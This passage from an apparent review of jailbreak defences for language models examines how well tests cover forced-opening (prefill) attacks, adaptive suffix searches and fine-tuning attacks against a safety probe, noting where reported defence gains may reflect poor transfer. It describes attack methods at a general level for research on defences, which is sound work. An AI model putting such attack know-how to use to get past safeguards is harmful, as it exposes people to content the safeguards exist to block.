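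Tests with unfamiliar openings cover a narrower range than it appears from their numbers. Qi and colleagues varied the length of the opening, but all their openings came from one jailbroken model, so the replies may have had much the same style. Zhu and colleagues made attacks far more successful by replacing the usual target opening with ones chosen for each model. According to research from February 2026, some reasoning models resist generic forced openings but not model-specific ones. A defence that passes a test with "Sure, here is" may therefore fail with an opening the model is more likely to produce.

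Adaptation is the hardest of the three to test, because the attack has to suit the defence. Gu and colleagues ran a suffix search that took the forced "I" into account and aimed for a friendly continuation. None of the attacks worked on any of their four models. But they developed the suffixes on Llama 2 alone, so the attacks may have failed on the other three models only because they did not transfer. In one example, Llama 2 began "I'm happy to help!" and then refused. This agrees with Zhu and colleagues' finding that a compliant opening is of little use to an attacker unless a harmful answer tends to follow it.

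When a defence is part of the model's weights, an attack that works directly on the trained model adapts to the defence. Two of Kumar and colleagues' five attacks do this, one by rewriting prompts in response to the model's replies and the other by using its token probabilities. Across all five, the curriculum lowered the average attack success rate from 37.4% with standard DPO to 20.9%. But the GCG suffixes in that average came from the models' original versions, so the lower rate could partly reflect poorer transfer.

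Zhang and colleagues considered an attacker who can fine-tune the model but not remove the checks. After the models were fine-tuned on harmful answers, the probe still detected about 90% of harmful replies on Gemma 2 and nearly all of them on Llama 2. Their main experiments did not include an attacker who searches for prompts that produce harmful answers the probe fails to detect.
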